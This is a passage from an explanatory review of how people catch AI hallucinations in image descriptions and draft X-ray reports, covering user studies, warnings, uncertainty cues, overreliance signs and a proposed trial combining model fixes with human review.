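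| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims the image could not confirm, flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's main finding is that people flagged 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version as with one description. Part of the increase probably comes from having more errors to find, since nine descriptions usually contain more wrong claims than one. To measure the miss rate, the researchers would need to divide the number of wrong claims each person caught by the number that person received.

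False alarms also increased, but by less than correct flags did. Of the flags in the table, 18 of 23 were justified when participants saw one description, and 91 of 104 were justified when they saw the combined version. Some false alarms occurred because participants mistook a difference in detail for a contradiction. One participant distrusted a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

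Participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags in the list condition. Some felt secure about claims on which all the models agreed. If all three models misread "6 mg" as "8 mg", the summary would list the wrong dose under agreements and might make users more confident in it. The method therefore misses errors that all the answers share, as do the agreement scores that developers use to decide which answers need review.

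Even so, 11 of the 15 participants ranked the short summary first, and all of them wanted to use the system again. Most found the full list tiring, because a screen reader has to read out the descriptions one after another. The three models are now old, and newer ones may disagree less. Users would then get fewer false alarms, but also fewer clues if the models share the remaining errors.

### Warnings, uncertainty and explanations

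An organisation can also change what accompanies the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on this. Most are text-only, so they are indirect evidence about images.

| What users see | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A general warning that the AI can make mistakes | Little or no change in behaviour |
| A description of where this AI tends to fail | People found more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task |
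| Sources, or a noticeable inconsistency | Less reliance on wrong answers |
| An explanation of the answer | More reliance on both right and wrong answers |
| Highlighting of words with low confidence | Changed behaviour in some experiments |

In one experiment, medical students received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, and a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often they took it. In another, a countermeasure made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific false statements they read. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person may do one without the others. Most experiments measure only reliance, so when a warning doesn't reduce it, researchers cannot tell whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it and relied on it anyway.

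A source helps because it makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check. For an image, the nearest equivalent of a source is a crop or box that shows the evidence for each claim. If a draft X-ray report says "Small amount of fluid beside the right lung, shown here", the radiologist can check that one place. If it says "Small amount of fluid, because the corner of the lung looks blunted", it may sound convincing even when the corner is sharp. However, a reviewer who looks only inside the box can miss findings elsewhere that the report left out. Reviewers could look at the X-ray before they see the draft, though this would use up some of the time the draft saves.

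Showing a model's uncertainty helps people catch errors only if its wrong answers tend to sound less certain. In Chen and colleagues' study, hedged wording such as "appears to be" accounted for five of the 24 flags when people had a single description. One participant judged a description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no such wording, although that image was among those with the most factual errors in their descriptions. Highlighting low-confidence words in a report has the same weakness. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted words will miss the model's confident mistakes, and may miss more of them than with no highlighting.

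Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that forcing people to think before they accept an answer also adds effort and may make them reject good advice. In a text-only experiment, they looked for signs of overreliance while 77 people used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. They had planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers.

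People less influenced by the chatbot's false statements read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. Those more influenced copied whole sections, kept returning to the chatbot's answers and often skipped the initial reading. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the wrong answer, so asking the same model again is a poor substitute for checking the source.

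Software for reading X-rays could record similar signs, such as whether the reviewer opened the image, enlarged the relevant area or approved the draft within a few seconds. It could then prompt a second look only when these signs suggest the report wasn't checked carefully, which would be less disruptive than a warning on every report. The signs would need testing with radiologists, since an expert may be able to approve a correct report quickly.

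A warning about the input can be more specific than any of these. A mirage looks like a normal answer, so the software could show the reviewer the exact image file that reached the model, or a notice that none did.

### People and AI together

Research on human oversight gives mixed results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which people caught errors by automated systems. It also notes the irony that organisations often introduce AI to improve on human judgement and then rely on the same people to correct it. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies say that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a radiologist and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes. Radiologists may accept wrong advice from the tool or reject correct advice because it comes from a machine.

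A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to fall short of the better of the two on decision-making tasks, and did better on content-creation tasks.

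Once fixes make a model accurate enough, reviewers may start to do more harm than good, because they introduce errors into some correct statements as well as correcting wrong ones. The same may be true of an automatic check on a draft.

People can also get poor results when using a good model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a text-only experiment in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

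### Testing the fix and the review together

None of these studies varied both the model fix and the human review. The mammography experiment varied whether the advice was correct, the hospital studies compared reports with and without drafts, and the study of blind users varied how the descriptions were presented. So the claim that a model fix and human review complement each other rests on combining studies of different people, models and tasks.

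Research on model fixes usually doesn't test how well people catch the errors that remain. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) presents a method for generating X-ray reports. Two physicians compared its reports with the original model's and found less of some kinds of unsupported content, but reports with errors were still common overall. The paper calls for a study in which at least two radiologists rate anonymised reports in random order and count missed findings, invented findings and other errors separately. That would measure the fix more reliably, but rating a report for research is different from correcting one during a working day.

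A direct test could use three sets of drafts for the same X-rays:

1. **Original drafts:** the unmodified model writes them, and 10% contain an error.
2. **Improved drafts:** the model with the fix writes them, and 5% contain an error.
3. **Half-corrected drafts:** these are the original drafts, but the researchers have corrected a random half of the errors, so 5% contain an error.

Radiologists would review the drafts either as usual or with extra help, such as a crop of the X-ray beside each claim. Each radiologist would see each X-ray only once, with the type of draft and review assigned at random. A separate panel would determine the right answers, using later scans where possible. The researchers would count the errors that reviewers missed and the correct statements they made wrong, and measure how long the reviews took.

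The half-corrected drafts separate two reasons why the miss rate might rise. They contain the same kinds of error as the original drafts, but fewer, so a higher miss rate would mean that reviewers become less alert when errors are rare. The improved drafts contain errors as often as the half-corrected ones, so if reviewers miss an even larger share of them, the errors that survive the fix must be harder to spot.

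The test would also show whether better review still helps after the fix. Suppose the extra help reduces escaped errors from 30 to 20 per 1,000 with the original model, and the fix alone reduces them to 15. If the help still removes a third of the escaped errors after the fix, 10 should remain. If 14 remain, the fix and the help mostly prevent the same errors. If 6 remain, each makes the other more effective.

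Such a trial would need many drafts because errors are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 60% requires about 42 faulty drafts in each group, or 840 drafts in total per group at an error rate of 5%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 356 faulty drafts, or more than 7,000 drafts per group. Reading those 7,000 drafts at 160 seconds each, roughly the average in the 12-hospital study, would take over 300 hours of radiologists' time. These figures hold only if every reading is independent, so a real trial would need more drafts. Adding errors to the drafts would reduce the number needed, but errors would then no longer be rare, which is the condition the trial is meant to study.
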